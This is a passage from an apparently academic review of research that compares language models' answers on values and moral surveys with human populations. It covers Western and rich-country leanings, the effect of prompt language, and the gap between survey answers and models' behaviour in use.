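To compare patterns across questions, Williams and colleagues calculated each group's average answer to each of the 175 questions with ordered options. For every pair of questions, they then correlated the averages across the ten groups. The result is one table of about 15,000 correlations for people and another for each steering method. They measured the similarity of the tables with a further correlation:

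| Compared with the human table | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Random halves of the survey, compared with each other | 0.999 |
| Persona prompts | 0.158 |
| Fine-tuned versions | 0.090 |
| Human averages shuffled between groups | −0.004 |

Fine-tuning did better on single questions and worse on the links between them, but both methods' results were far closer to shuffled data than to the survey. A test of one small model can't show how well current large models would do. With only ten groups, the links also depend heavily on which groups the researcher includes. Quite different links might stand out in a version with 30 countries.

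### What a country's name contributes

When a steered model does reproduce differences between groups, it may be relying on a single label. Wang (2026) tested this with the European Social Survey in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*. Silicon sampling means using language models to simulate survey respondents. Given profiles with up to 20 characteristics, two small open models answered 42 questions as 685 real respondents from each of 30 countries.

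For each question, Wang correlated the countries' average answers in the survey with those from the model. When Qwen 2.5-7B was given only respondents' sex, age and birth year, the median correlation was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and the name alone did just as well. Adding education, income, politics and other details did not consistently improve the correlation.

The model could hardly distinguish between people within a country. The median correlation between its answers and individual respondents' answers was at most 0.028, while a simple regression on five demographic traits reached 0.210. When Wang repeated the simulation, 95% of the variation within countries came from random differences between runs. The regression had the advantage of being fitted to the survey itself, but its higher correlation shows that the profiles contained information the model didn't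 use. The model's answers also varied only about 60% as much as people's.

Averaging the survey results of a country's neighbors predicted the country's own averages better than the model did, with a typical error of 5.6% of the answer scale compared with the model's 18%. The neighbors' average is a demanding but fair baseline for claims that a steered model represents a country, because it requires no knowledge of that country beyond its location.

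The two worst results were on moral questions. The correlation across countries was −0.82 on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, and −0.73 on whether same-sex couples should be allowed to adopt. The model seemed to rank tolerant countries as intolerant. Higher numbers on these questions mean stronger disagreement, but the prompt gave only the range, and the model apparently treated higher numbers as agreement. In a follow-up experiment, Wang stated in words what each end of the scale meant. Adding the country's name then improved the ranking on 8 of 10 questions with scales of this kind, whereas with numbers alone it had tended to make the ranking worse.

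This is a real case of the reversed model from the invented example, and a structure score based only on distances could have missed it. Both of Wang's models were small, and larger ones may interpret a bare scale correctly. Still, a researcher who finds a country's moral views reversed in a model's answers should check the answer scale first.

### Asking about the disagreement directly

Dillion and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have underestimated models by asking the wrong question. They accept that a model asked the same thing repeatedly gives answers that are too similar, and they suggest asking it how human answers are distributed instead.

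To test whether models reproduce disagreement within a population, the researchers used the 144 moral scenarios from their comparison of averages, which Americans had rated from −4 to 4. The participants came from an online platform and matched the US population on ethnicity, gender and age. The researchers used three methods to get a distribution of ratings from each model. In the first, the model rated every scenario 500 times. In the second, it estimated the share of people who would choose each of the nine ratings. In the third, it estimated the mean and standard deviation of people's ratings, which the researchers used to draw a bell-shaped curve.

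They also used 36 questions about family values with fixed answer options, from an International Social Survey Programme module covering 32 countries. The table shows each method's error as a total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change to match people's. The Wasserstein distance, in steps along the scale, is in parentheses. The family-values figures are for the 32 countries combined.

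| | 500 separate answers | Estimated shares | Estimated mean and spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, US scenarios | 0.54 (1.10) | 0.27 (0.61) | 0.30 (0.65) |
| GPT-3.5, US scenarios | 0.65 (1.43) | 0.47 (1.61) | 0.32 (0.72) |
| Qwen-3-32B, US scenarios | 0.63 (1.16) | 0.55 (1.92) | 0.37 (1.02) |
| GPT-4.1, family values | 0.52 (0.85) | 0.13 (0.28) | 0.27 (0.38) |
| Llama 3.3, family values | 0.55 (0.90) | 0.24 (0.50) | 0.30 (0.47) |

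Asking the models to estimate the shares halved GPT-5's error and cut GPT-4.1's by three-quarters. It worked less well for GPT-3.5 and Qwen, whose estimates matched the population less closely than their repeated answers did, as measured by Wasserstein distance. Qwen also gave usable shares for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. The methods ranked in the same order by Jensen-Shannon distance, the study's third measure, as by total variation distance.

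Part of the gain may come from adding any reasonable amount of spread. A useful baseline would add the same spread around the model's average for every scenario. The models could partly predict which scenarios divide people, since GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation correlated with the real ones at 0.53. The family-values data came out after both models' training data ended, so the models can't have memorized those results, but they may have learned from the module's four earlier rounds.

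Dillion and colleagues also had Llama 3.3 answer as 16,000 real respondents. Its pooled answers were closer to the human distribution than repeated sampling (a total variation distance of 0.37), but not as close as its estimated shares. Its answers correlated at 0.28 with those of the individual respondents. That figure combines all 36 questions, so a program could get a positive correlation just by giving higher answers to the questions that tend to get them, without distinguishing one respondent from another.

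The better methods all test predicted answers. Their prompts had the model imagine a sample of people and estimate how they would respond. In the repeated ratings of the US scenarios, the model instead gave default answers, judging the act itself. The improvement therefore doesn't show that GPT-5's own moral judgments are any more varied than earlier studies found.

The reply also doesn't show who disagrees with whom. A model could correctly estimate that half of a country approves of divorce and still be wrong about which half. Researchers could test this by asking the model for the share who approve in each group, then using those estimates to calculate how views differ between groups.

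It isn't obvious that a model's default answers should vary as a population's do. *Who Gets the Kidney?* notes that some critics think it unfair to compare repeated answers from one model with single answers from many people. One person asked about divorce 100 times would probably give much the same answer each time. The comparison is fair if the claim is that the model mirrors the distribution of a population's views, but not if the claim is only that it mirrors the most common view.

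## Testing for a lean toward Western, educated and rich populations

Studies that compare a model with many countries usually find it closest to rich Western ones. On the cultural map, for example, GPT-4o was near Finland and far from Jordan. This may mean that the model gives Western answers by default or that its estimates are more accurate for Western countries, but it may only mean that survey data from those countries are easier to match.

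### Distance from the United States

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, gave a GPT model the questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. They drew 1,000 answers to each question and compared the results on 262 variables with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. They measured GPT's similarity to each nation by correlating its average answers with that nation's average answers across all the variables. Similarity fell as a nation's cultural distance from the United States increased, with a correlation of −0.70 across the 49 nations for which a distance was available.

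Muthukrishna and colleagues published this measure of distance in 2020. It adapts the fixation index, which biologists use to compare the genes of different populations. The Association for Psychological Science explains that survey answers take the place of gene variants. In its simplest form, for one yes-or-no question:

distance = variance between the two populations / total variance

Suppose 80% of people in one country and 40% in another call divorce acceptable. If both countries count equally, the overall figure is 60%, and the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Each country is 20 points from the overall figure, so the variance between them is 0.2² = 0.04. The distance between the countries is the share of the total variance that lies between them, 0.04 / 0.24, or about 0.17. The full index combines many questions and has a theoretical range from 0 to 1. *The “WEIRDEST” Organizations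 in the World?* uses a country's distance from the United States to measure how WEIRD it is.

Muthukrishna and colleagues used the 2005 and 2010 waves of the World Values Survey, according to *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*. The distances and the similarity scores in *Which Humans?* therefore come from the same survey, though from different waves. This makes a downward slope almost inevitable for any set of answers that resembles Americans'. If we replaced GPT's answers with Canadians' average answers, similarity would very probably still fall with distance from the United States, because countries that differ from the United States in this survey mostly differ from Canada as well. We can't easily tell whether −0.70 is remarkable without the same figure for each nation in the sample.

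The slope also doesn't show how close the model is to Americans. Suppose the United States averages 7 on a 10-point scale of permissiveness, and five other countries average 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2. A model that scores 10 is 3 points from the United States and 4 to 8 points from the others. Its distance from a country rises by one point for each point between that country and the United States, yet the model is as far from the United States as the country that averages 4 is.

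In a cluster analysis by Atari and colleagues, GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, then to a group including Canada, Great Britain, Australia and Germany. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were the farthest away. But when the researchers reduced the answers to their main dimensions, GPT was an outlier from the nations on two of the first four. They conclude that GPT is unlike any human population and that its closest neighbors are WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). This is a weaker claim than that GPT gives American answers.

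The study's better evidence for a lean is that similarity also correlated at 0.85 with the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, schooling and life expectancy, and at 0.85 with the logarithm of income per person. Neither measure comes from the World Values Survey, so these correlations aren't circular. Development accounts for about 72% of the variation in similarity (the square of 0.85), against 49% for cultural distance. The two percentages may be based on different sets of countries, but GPT seems to lean at least as much toward rich countries as toward American culture.

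### Taking the five traits apart

Western countries also tend to be rich, educated, industrialized and democratic, so a simple correlation can't show which of these traits matters. In *Whose Values Prevail?*, Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025) scored 64 countries and territories on each trait separately. They classified each as Western or not, and measured education by years of schooling, industrialization by an index of industrial performance, wealth by national income per person and democracy by a rating of political rights.

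They then gave GPT-3.5 Instruct 47 World Values Survey questions, telling it to answer as an average person, with or without naming the country. They chose this old model because GPT-4 gave extreme probabilities and refused more often. In a regression on the Wasserstein distance between the model and each country, only two of the five traits made a clear difference: Rich, with a standardized coefficient of −0.47, and Western, with −0.32. Negative coefficients mean a closer match. The other three were between −0.13 and 0.01.

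Joseph Henrich, one of the psychologists who coined the term WEIRD, objects to this kind of analysis. Qi and colleagues report his view that the term is a "backronym", a phrase chosen to fit a word, and was meant to make researchers notice a problem. In his view, as they report it, there is no theory in which each letter names a separate influence on psychology. They reply that they assume no such theory and only want to know which parts of the acronym go with a closer match.

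Henrich's objection is a good reason not to treat the five coefficients as causal effects. Income, for example, might be a proxy for secular institutions, urban life or many other things. But the analysis can still help identify the countries a model matches worst. When the researchers grouped countries by how well the steered answers fitted them, major East Asian countries and Russia fitted about as well as the group containing the United States. A study that uses only Japan or South Korea as its non-Western comparison would therefore miss the worst mismatches.

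The ranking of Rich above Western is much less certain. Judging by the published p-values, each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.16, which is as large as the difference between them.

### Differences between people within Europe

A model that is closest to rich countries isn't necessarily closest to rich people. Wightman, Bied and De Bie tested for both in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, using the answers of 50,116 people from the 2023–24 round of the European Social Survey, which covered 29 European countries and Israel. They put the same questions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek. Each model answered every question 20 times in English, with no country or persona named, and the researchers kept its most common answer. They scored each person against each model:

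score = average over questions of 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

The main analysis used the 45 questions that all ten models answered. Average scores ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 and one version of Mistral Medium to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7. Scores differed less between groups of people than between models, but the group differences mostly followed the same pattern in all ten models.

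| Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Swedes | Bulgarians | 0.090 |
| Protestants | Muslims | 0.051 |
| People most comfortable on their household income | People who find it hardest to live on theirs | 0.039 |
| Women | Men | 0.010 |

Scores also rose with education, with a noticeable jump between people with a master's degree and those with a doctorate. They were higher for white-collar workers, people interested in politics and the less religious. But people on farms or in the countryside scored higher than those in any other type of neighborhood, which doesn't fit the picture of an urban elite.

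On a question with five options, the income difference of 0.039 equals about a fifth of a step, and the difference between Sweden and Bulgaria equals just under half a step. These differences are modest, but they are averages over 45 questions, and a large disagreement on a few questions could produce the same average as a small disagreement on all of them. Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions on gender equality and on gay men and lesbians may account for much of the gap by religion, because most models either support equal rights or refuse to answer.

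The researchers used post-stratification weights within each country but didn't weight countries by population, so that the largest countries wouldn't dominate. But the group averages pool respondents from all the countries, so Bulgaria (2,239 respondents) counts almost as much as Germany (2,420), and the score for "Muslims" or "people with doctorates" describes neither Europeans in general nor the average country. Part of the gap between Protestants and Muslims may reflect where they live.

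Another weakness of the score is that it depends on how spread out a group's answers are. If a model answers 3 on a five-point question, a group in which everyone answers 3 scores 1, but a group split evenly between 2 and 4 scores 0.8, even though its average answer is also 3. Groups that tend to choose the ends of the scale will look far from any model that answers near the middle.

To check whether response style could explain their results, the researchers scored an artificial model that always chose the midpoint. Some groups scored lower than others against it, but the pattern differed from the main results. They conclude that response style can't explain the core findings, though it may explain part of the pattern for Mistral Large and one of the Claude Opus models. (The main text names Opus 4.7, but the appendix names Opus 4.6.) If Opus 4.7 does favor the midpoint, its top score is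 less impressive.

### Whether the mix of people explains the countries

Sweden might score higher than Bulgaria simply because it has more of the kinds of people who score highly everywhere. Wightman and colleagues tested this with inverse propensity weighting, which estimates what each country's average would be if all countries had the same mix of people.

Two hypothetical countries have 1,000 respondents each, of whom 800 are religious in Country A and 200 in Country B. In both countries, religious people score 0.60 against a model and everyone else scores 0.70, so Country A averages 0.62 and Country B 0.68. A respondent's propensity is the probability of living in their country, given their traits. In Country A, it is 0.8 for religious people and 0.2 for the rest. Each person's weight is one divided by their propensity, so religious people there get a weight of 1.25 and the others get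 5. The 800 religious respondents now count as 1,000 people, and so do the 200 others, which raises Country A's average to 0.65. The same procedure lowers Country B's average to 0.65, closing the gap.

The study estimated propensities from 15 traits, including education, income, occupation, religion and age, and multiplied the resulting weights by the survey's own weights. Most of the differences between countries remained. The standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 0.0231 to 0.0228 for DeepSeek V4. The largest drop, for Mistral Large, was about 15%.

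The method works only if every kind of person lives in every country. If a country has hardly any Orthodox Christians, there is too little data to tell how Orthodox Christians there would answer, and the few in the sample would get enormous weights. The researchers therefore set a minimum propensity of 0.01, which affected 4.6% of respondents. The reweighted samples still differed noticeably in religion, so religion could explain some of the apparent differences between countries, but the mix of people seems unlikely to explain most of them.

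The type of question matters more. A respondent's country alone explained 15% to 22% of the variation in individual scores for most models, about as much as all 15 personal traits together. A second analysis used only the 21 questions about basic values, which ask how much the respondent resembles someone who, for example, cares about tradition or wants to be rich. In that analysis, country explained much less of the variation than before for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, and much less than the traits did. For Claude Opus 4.6, however, country remained far more important than the traits.

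The full set also includes questions about issues such as adoption by same-sex couples, climate change and trust in the European Parliament. Answers to these probably depend more on a country's politics and media. A study of issues is therefore likely to find that models favor some countries, while a study of abstract values may find that they favor some kinds of people, even with the same models and respondents.

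### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Few of the countries that models are said to represent worst are in Europe. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used data from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate behaviors were in 150 scenarios. The scenarios combined 15 behaviors, such as arguing, flirting and reading a newspaper, with 10 situations. Ratings ran from −2.5 to 2.5.

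The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating of each scenario in each society, five times each. The answers are therefore predictions of how people in each society would respond, not the models' default answers. The analysis of GPT-5 was exploratory, and the researchers registered its two main findings as hypotheses before testing the other three models.

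| | Spread between societies, compared with the survey | Correlation across societies | Correlation across scenarios within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the societies' averages on one scenario. All four models estimated it at less than half its measured size. Part of the measured spread is sampling error, and the models' estimates are between 47% and 54% of what remains after removing it.

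The models ranked the scenarios well within a society, because almost everywhere some behaviors are much more acceptable than others. They were much worse at identifying which societies are more accepting of a given behavior. The correlation across societies also depended on the topic. For GPT-5, it was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.07 for talking. The models did better on behaviors that people described as vulgar, possibly because people write more about cultural differences in these behaviors.

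The models' errors were smaller in more developed societies. After Eriksson and colleagues removed each society's overall tendency toward high or low ratings, the correlation between error and the Human Development Index ranged from −0.52 to −0.77. Most of this relationship, and for some models all of it, disappeared when they adjusted for two features of the survey data. The first was how far a society's pattern of ratings differed from that of the other societies, and the second, which mattered more, was how widely its average ratings varied from scenario to scenario. The correlation alone is therefore not strong evidence that models know more about rich societies.

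The second feature matters because the models exaggerated the differences between scenarios. Suppose a model estimates an average rating of 2 for one scenario and −2 for another in every society. If the actual averages are 1.5 and −1.5 in Society A, and 0.5 and −0.5 in Society B, the model is off by 0.5 for both scenarios in A and by 1.5 for both in B. The model therefore looks three times as accurate in Society A, even though its estimates are the same for both societies. More developed societies tended to have widely spread ratings like Society A's.

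The adjustment weakens the inference that smaller errors mean better knowledge. It can't settle the matter, because development and this spread were closely correlated (0.71), which makes their effects hard to separate. It also doesn't make the estimates more accurate for people in Society B. Another result in the supplement weakens the inference further. The researchers measured how much of each society's departure from the worldwide average the models recovered, with 1 meaning all of it. GPT-5 recovered 0.25 for Western societies, a category that included all of Europe, and 0.38 for Asian ones. All four models recovered the most for Asian societies.

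When the prompt didn't name a society, the models showed a different kind of lean. Three of the four gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave ratings closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. But these ratings weren't especially close to Americans' actual ratings. Ranking the 90 societies by how close their surveyed ratings were to each model's put the United States between 4th and 24th. Comparing a model's default answers only with its own estimates for Americans would therefore overstate how American those answers are.

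### Can mostly student samples support this?

On average, 70% of each society's participants were students, and the mean age was 28. The samples were opt-in, and the researchers didn't weight the averages. They ran several checks of varying strength.

The best check of the survey's samples compared their results on three values with those from nationally representative samples. Across 70 or more societies, the correlations were 0.73 for valuing freedom of choice, 0.74 for views on gender equality and 0.85 for belief in God. The survey's samples therefore seem to capture broad differences between societies. But a correlation of 0.73 leaves almost half of the variation unexplained, and values may be easier to capture than norms about singing or eating.

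The researchers also found that students' averages were almost identical to the full samples' averages, with a correlation of 0.98 across 54 societies. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because students make up most of the full samples. If students made up 70% of each sample, and their averages varied as much as non-students' averages but were unrelated to them, the correlation would still be about 0.92. The comparison also can't show how people outside the samples, such as older villagers, would have answered.

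Finally, they asked GPT-5 to estimate the ratings of university students instead of people in general. The correlation with students' actual ratings was 0.30, compared with 0.28 for the general prompt. Naming the right population barely helped, but a model with little information about students in, say, Rwanda would not improve even if the mismatch between the two populations were real.

The finding that models understate differences between societies seems fairly reliable. Students in different countries may well resemble one another more than their parents do. If so, the true differences are larger than the survey shows, and the models understate them even more. Differences in recruitment between the study's 125 sites could have the opposite effect, by adding variation unrelated to culture. The weak correlation across societies is more sensitive to sampling problems, because a few badly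 recruited samples could put societies in the wrong order.

### Asking in the local language

If English prompts produce Western answers, asking in the local language might remove the lean. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested this with GPT-4o-mini and 13 moral questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. For each country, they asked every question ten times in each language the surveys had used there, then weighted the languages by how many people had answered in each.

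The answers varied between languages but matched English-speaking and Western European countries best. On abortion, divorce, homosexuality, euthanasia and casual sex, they clustered around the values typical of WEIRD countries whatever the language. The model condemned bribery and tax evasion almost everywhere, while its answers on political violence varied more between countries than people's answers do. On the first set of topics, the paper is inconsistent about whether the model was stricter or more permissive than people outside the West, so the size of these gaps is more informative than their direction.

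This design can't separate countries that share a language, since Argentina, Chile and Mexico, for example, all get the same Spanish answers. Eriksson and colleagues avoided the problem by naming the society as well as changing the language. None of the four models, in English or in Arabic, reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, which had used the same Arabic questionnaire.

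Asking in local languages raised the correlation with the survey by 0.04 to 0.12 across 16 societies. It also increased the spread between societies, but a larger spread isn't always more accurate. For Claude Opus 4.6, the spread doubled from 41% to 82% of the spread measured in the survey, while the correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. When the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages, using a country's own language brought the extra variation closer to the real differences for only two of the four models.

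Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, found that a model's lean toward American opinion depends on the language. They asked nine models from Google, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI to imagine the answers of ten randomly chosen people on a topic, without naming a country. Another model labeled each imagined answer as for or against, and the researchers compared the share on each side with survey data. They counted a model as leaning toward the United States if its answers matched American opinion better than opinion in the countries where the language is native.

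| Language of the prompt | Models that leaned toward the United States |
|---|---|
| English | 9 of 9 |
| Portuguese | 9 of 9 |
| Danish | 1 of 9 |
| Dutch | 0 of 9 |

Using a local language can therefore remove the American lean, at least for two small, rich European countries. However, the models answered less consistently than people did, and models that were better at a language weren't reliably closer to the values of its speakers. Four languages are also too few to show why Portuguese differed from Danish and Dutch.

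### What might cause the lean

Atari and colleagues think the most likely cause is training text. They cite a United Nations estimate that about 3.6 billion people had no internet access in 2023. English also dominates the text available to developers. Atari and colleagues call the result "WEIRD in, WEIRD out". The Danish and Dutch results fit this explanation. Rystrøm and colleagues reasoned that prompts in these languages should produce local values if training text determined the answers, but answers closer to the United States if later training did, because most of that training is in English. The Portuguese result is harder to explain this way. The researchers suggest that text from several countries gives a less uniform picture, but that doesn't obviously explain why a mixture of Brazilian and Portuguese text would produce American answers.

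Qi and colleagues looked for indirect evidence of the same cause, since developers rarely publish their training data. They used each country's number of internet users, the share of its people who are online and its internet freedom rating as rough measures of how much the country contributes to that data. Only internet freedom helped explain the lean. Their published estimates imply that it accounts for about a quarter of the link between wealth and a close match. But the East Asian countries and Russia matched well without especially high internet freedom, so something else must be involved. In the European data, people who spend the most time online had above-average scores, as the explanation predicts, but so did people who spend the least.

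Human feedback could also produce a lean if the raters, or the companies' instructions to them, favor the views of educated Westerners. OpinionQA's results suggest that feedback can change whose answers a model resembles, but none of the studies in this section isolated its effect. The closest evidence is that models from American, French and Chinese companies had similar patterns across European groups. A single company's raters couldn't explain that similarity, but similar training practices at all the companies could. A more direct test would compare base models with the chat models developed from them, using the same questions and countries.

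Survey response style and the shape of the human data can make a model look Western even if its answers have no lean. Response style seems to be a minor factor in the European study, where the main pattern held after the midpoint check. The shape of the data seems to explain most of the link between development and accuracy in the study of everyday norms. It could also affect the results of *Which Humans?*, since a model has less variation to match in a country whose average answers vary little from question to question.

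A simple check is to compare each country's answers with those of an invented respondent, whose answer to each question is the average over all the countries. If this respondent also matches rich countries best, at least part of the model's apparent lean comes from the human data.

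## Checking survey answers against what the model does in use

People rarely ask a chatbot a multiple-choice survey question. They are more likely to say that their sister wants a divorce and ask what to tell her. Most comparisons of models with populations assume that the model's reply would express the same view as its answer to a survey question about whether divorce is justifiable.

A match between a model's survey answers and Germans' matters to most readers because so many people ask models for advice. Applying that match to advice assumes that the model's survey answers reflect what it does in use, and that assumption needs testing. A researcher who claims only that the survey answers match doesn't need to assume this.

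### Forced choices and open answers

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements about economics, religion, sex and society. It offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Of 12 earlier papers that gave the test to language models, 10 used prompts meant to make the model pick an option. Without such a prompt, three of the four GPT models in the new study never picked an option. The researchers read 100 answers that didn't fit the format, from ten models, and found that 63 gave arguments for both sides.

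They then had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B express an opinion on each statement in more natural forms, such as a blog post, using ten prompts. GPT-4 classified the texts as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels matched the researchers' on 199 of 200 texts. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements when it chose an option but mostly disagreed with them when it wrote freely. Mistral did the same on 23 statements, and neither model shifted from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any statement.

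If the models' answers were merely unstable, some should have moved in each direction. They all moved the same way, which looks more like a response bias, either toward agreeing in multiple choice or toward disagreeing in essays. The open prompts also told the model to take a clear stance, so they only partly resembled ordinary use. Both models are now several generations old, so the share of answers that flipped shouldn't be read as an estimate for current models.

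Forced choice is still more practical for large studies. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it for a study with millions of responses, where longer open answers would have cost too much to generate. The paper also cites evidence that models' political leanings are in the same direction on different tests. That is reassuring about the choice of questionnaire, but two multiple-choice tests can agree with each other and both differ from what a model writes in conversation.

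### From abstract values to concrete cases

Researchers have also compared what models endorse in the abstract with how they judge particular acts. In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and had them rate 68 short descriptions of wrongdoing, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers. Each conversation included both tests, and there were 182 valid conversations from GPT-4 and 158 from Claude. The questionnaire scores explained less than 8% of the variation in the wrongdoing ratings in most cases and about 10% at best, compared with 17% to 38% among people. Nunes and colleagues concluded that the models behaved as hypocrites.

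That conclusion goes too far, because the researchers treated each conversation as a separate participant. People differ in how much they value loyalty, and this shows in their judgments of disloyal acts. Repeated runs of one model differ mostly by chance, so the two sets of scores would probably be unrelated even if the model applied its values consistently. A better test would compare many models, or check whether a model judges violations of its highest-rated values most harshly. Both models are also long out of date.

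Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, tested seven models on 7,392 cases, one for each combination of 56 values, 12 countries and 11 topics such as work and religion. In each case, each model rated its agreement with the value, then separately chose between two actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. The models' choices contradicted their stated values in 14% to 19% of cases.

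The paper's main measure, an F1 score, makes the gap look larger. It ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is perfect, although the two models contradicted themselves about equally often (19% and 15% of cases). Models agreed with most values, but F1 as used here ignores every case where a model endorsed both the value and the matching action. The researchers estimate that random answers would score about 0.3.

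Some of the contradictions may come from the actions themselves. In a check of a sample of 90, 27 people from the relevant cultures judged 88% of the actions correct. One action meant to reject loyalty was publicly criticizing fellow believers when one disagrees with them, which a loyal person might well do. Choosing between two written actions is also still a multiple-choice test, so the study provides little evidence of what a model would tell a user.

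In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) let newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answer more freely. They gave ten models a standard questionnaire on ten basic values, then asked questions in which two of those values conflict. For example, a proposal for mass surveillance brings security into conflict with independence. GPT-4o rated how strongly each reply expressed each value on a scale from 1 to 6. Its scores correlated with those of three human coders about as well as the coders' scores did with one another.

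All ten models gave tradition and benevolence higher relative priority in the conflict scenarios than in the questionnaire, by 0.78 and 0.64 points on average. Conformity fell in nine of them, by 0.99 on average across the ten. Because the models shifted in the same direction, the scenarios may explain part of the change. People might have shifted the same way, but none answered the questions, so we can't tell. The researchers also asked the models to argue for one side, for example as a security official or a civil-rights activist. The expressed values shifted toward the assigned side in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, so a user who assigns a role can probably get an answer quite different from the survey's.

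### How context changes the verdict

A survey question usually leaves out who is affected and what is at stake, while a request for advice includes both. For *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) rewrote 302 moral dilemmas, including one in which the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill a gang leader. They wrote up to three new versions of each, which spelled out the benefits of breaking the moral rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with people close to the reader, such as "your family". Each of 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered every version 60 times.

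Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule when the dilemmas included context, most often by 5 to 15 percentage points. A survey with bare questions could therefore make a model look stricter than it is when users describe their situation. But the models that were stricter on the bare dilemmas generally remained stricter than the others. The published regression results imply a correlation of more than 0.9 between models' average scores with and without each kind of context. All versions asked for a choice between two actions, so this doesn't show that the models would rank the same way in open conversation.

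132 unpaid volunteers answered 20 of the dilemmas. Each person saw one version of each dilemma and chose by gut feeling, as instructed. Like the models, they became more willing to break the rule, by 8 points when the benefits were explicit, 11 when the suffering was vivid and 12 when the victims were close to them. But most models reacted most strongly to explicit benefits.

This is good evidence that people like these volunteers respond to context, by amounts broadly similar to the models'. It can't show how people in general respond, because 86% of the volunteers had a European cultural background and 71% were under 35. It also doesn't establish which kind of context matters most to people. The 95% confidence intervals for the three shifts overlap heavily (4 to 13 points, 4 to 18 and 5 to 19), and Sauter and Schirmer suggest that the gut-feeling instruction may have weakened the effect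 of explicit benefits.

The group is too small to show which model responds most like people. With four versions of each dilemma, only about 33 people answered each version, so the margin of error for a single version is about 17 points. For the change between two versions, the margin is about 24 points, twice the average shifts. Even a model that responded exactly as people do would correlate imperfectly with such noisy data. The paper's finding that a model can match people on the bare dilemmas without matching their response to context is plausible, but confirming it would take a larger sample.

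### When a gap matters

People don't always act on their stated values either. Shen and colleagues cite a long line of research showing this, including a study of recycling among Hong Kong students. In the comparison by Nunes and colleagues, the questionnaire left at least 62% of the variation in people's ratings unexplained, even though they only had to rate written descriptions. Pollsters still learn something from surveys because people who report stricter views tend to judge and act more strictly. A gap between a model's survey answers and its behavior therefore doesn't by itself rule out using surveys on models.

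It would be much more serious if models, or topics, ranked differently in survey answers than in open answers. The table shows two possible results for three invented models, measured as the share of replies that treat divorce as acceptable.

| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Open answers, same order | 55% | 35% | 15% |
| Open answers, different order | 30% | 50% | 45% |

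In the middle row, every model is 15 points stricter in conversation than in the survey, but X is still the most permissive. In the last row, X is the strictest of the three in conversation, so the survey results would mislead a user who relied on them to choose a model.

A uniform shift can still change which model is closest to a population. If 50% of a country's adults call divorce acceptable in a survey, Y's survey answers match that figure exactly, but X's answers in conversation are closest to it. Yet those adults might also be 15 points stricter when advising a friend, and then Y would match them again. To find out, a researcher needs people's answers to the same realistic requests the models were given.

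### Whether the order holds

Existing tests of whether survey answers and use give the same ranking are discouraging, though few concern specific moral issues. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared two rankings of ten basic values for each of eight open models, one from a questionnaire and one from how probable the model found various replies to real users' questions. The correlation between them averaged about 0.3, ranging from 0.72 for one Qwen model to −0.08 for another, while two questionnaires on the same values correlated at 0.74. People's questionnaire scores did help predict which of these replies they identified with, so the replies have some relation to what the questionnaire measures. But GPT-4o wrote the replies, so the probability a model gives them is only an indirect guide to what it would write itself.

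Tests of whether questionnaires rank models correctly have similar results. Jung and colleagues compared models' sexism scores with the wording of their reference letters for men and women, racism scores with the neighborhoods they recommended to Black and white users, and moral scores with their advice on everyday dilemmas. The correlations were weak or negative, and for sexism and racism, models with better test scores tended to do worse in practice. The study used only 16 models and one task per trait, so this is suggestive at best. Agreeing with hostile statements about women and calling female candidates "warm" in a letter may also be separate problems, and a model can have the second without the first.

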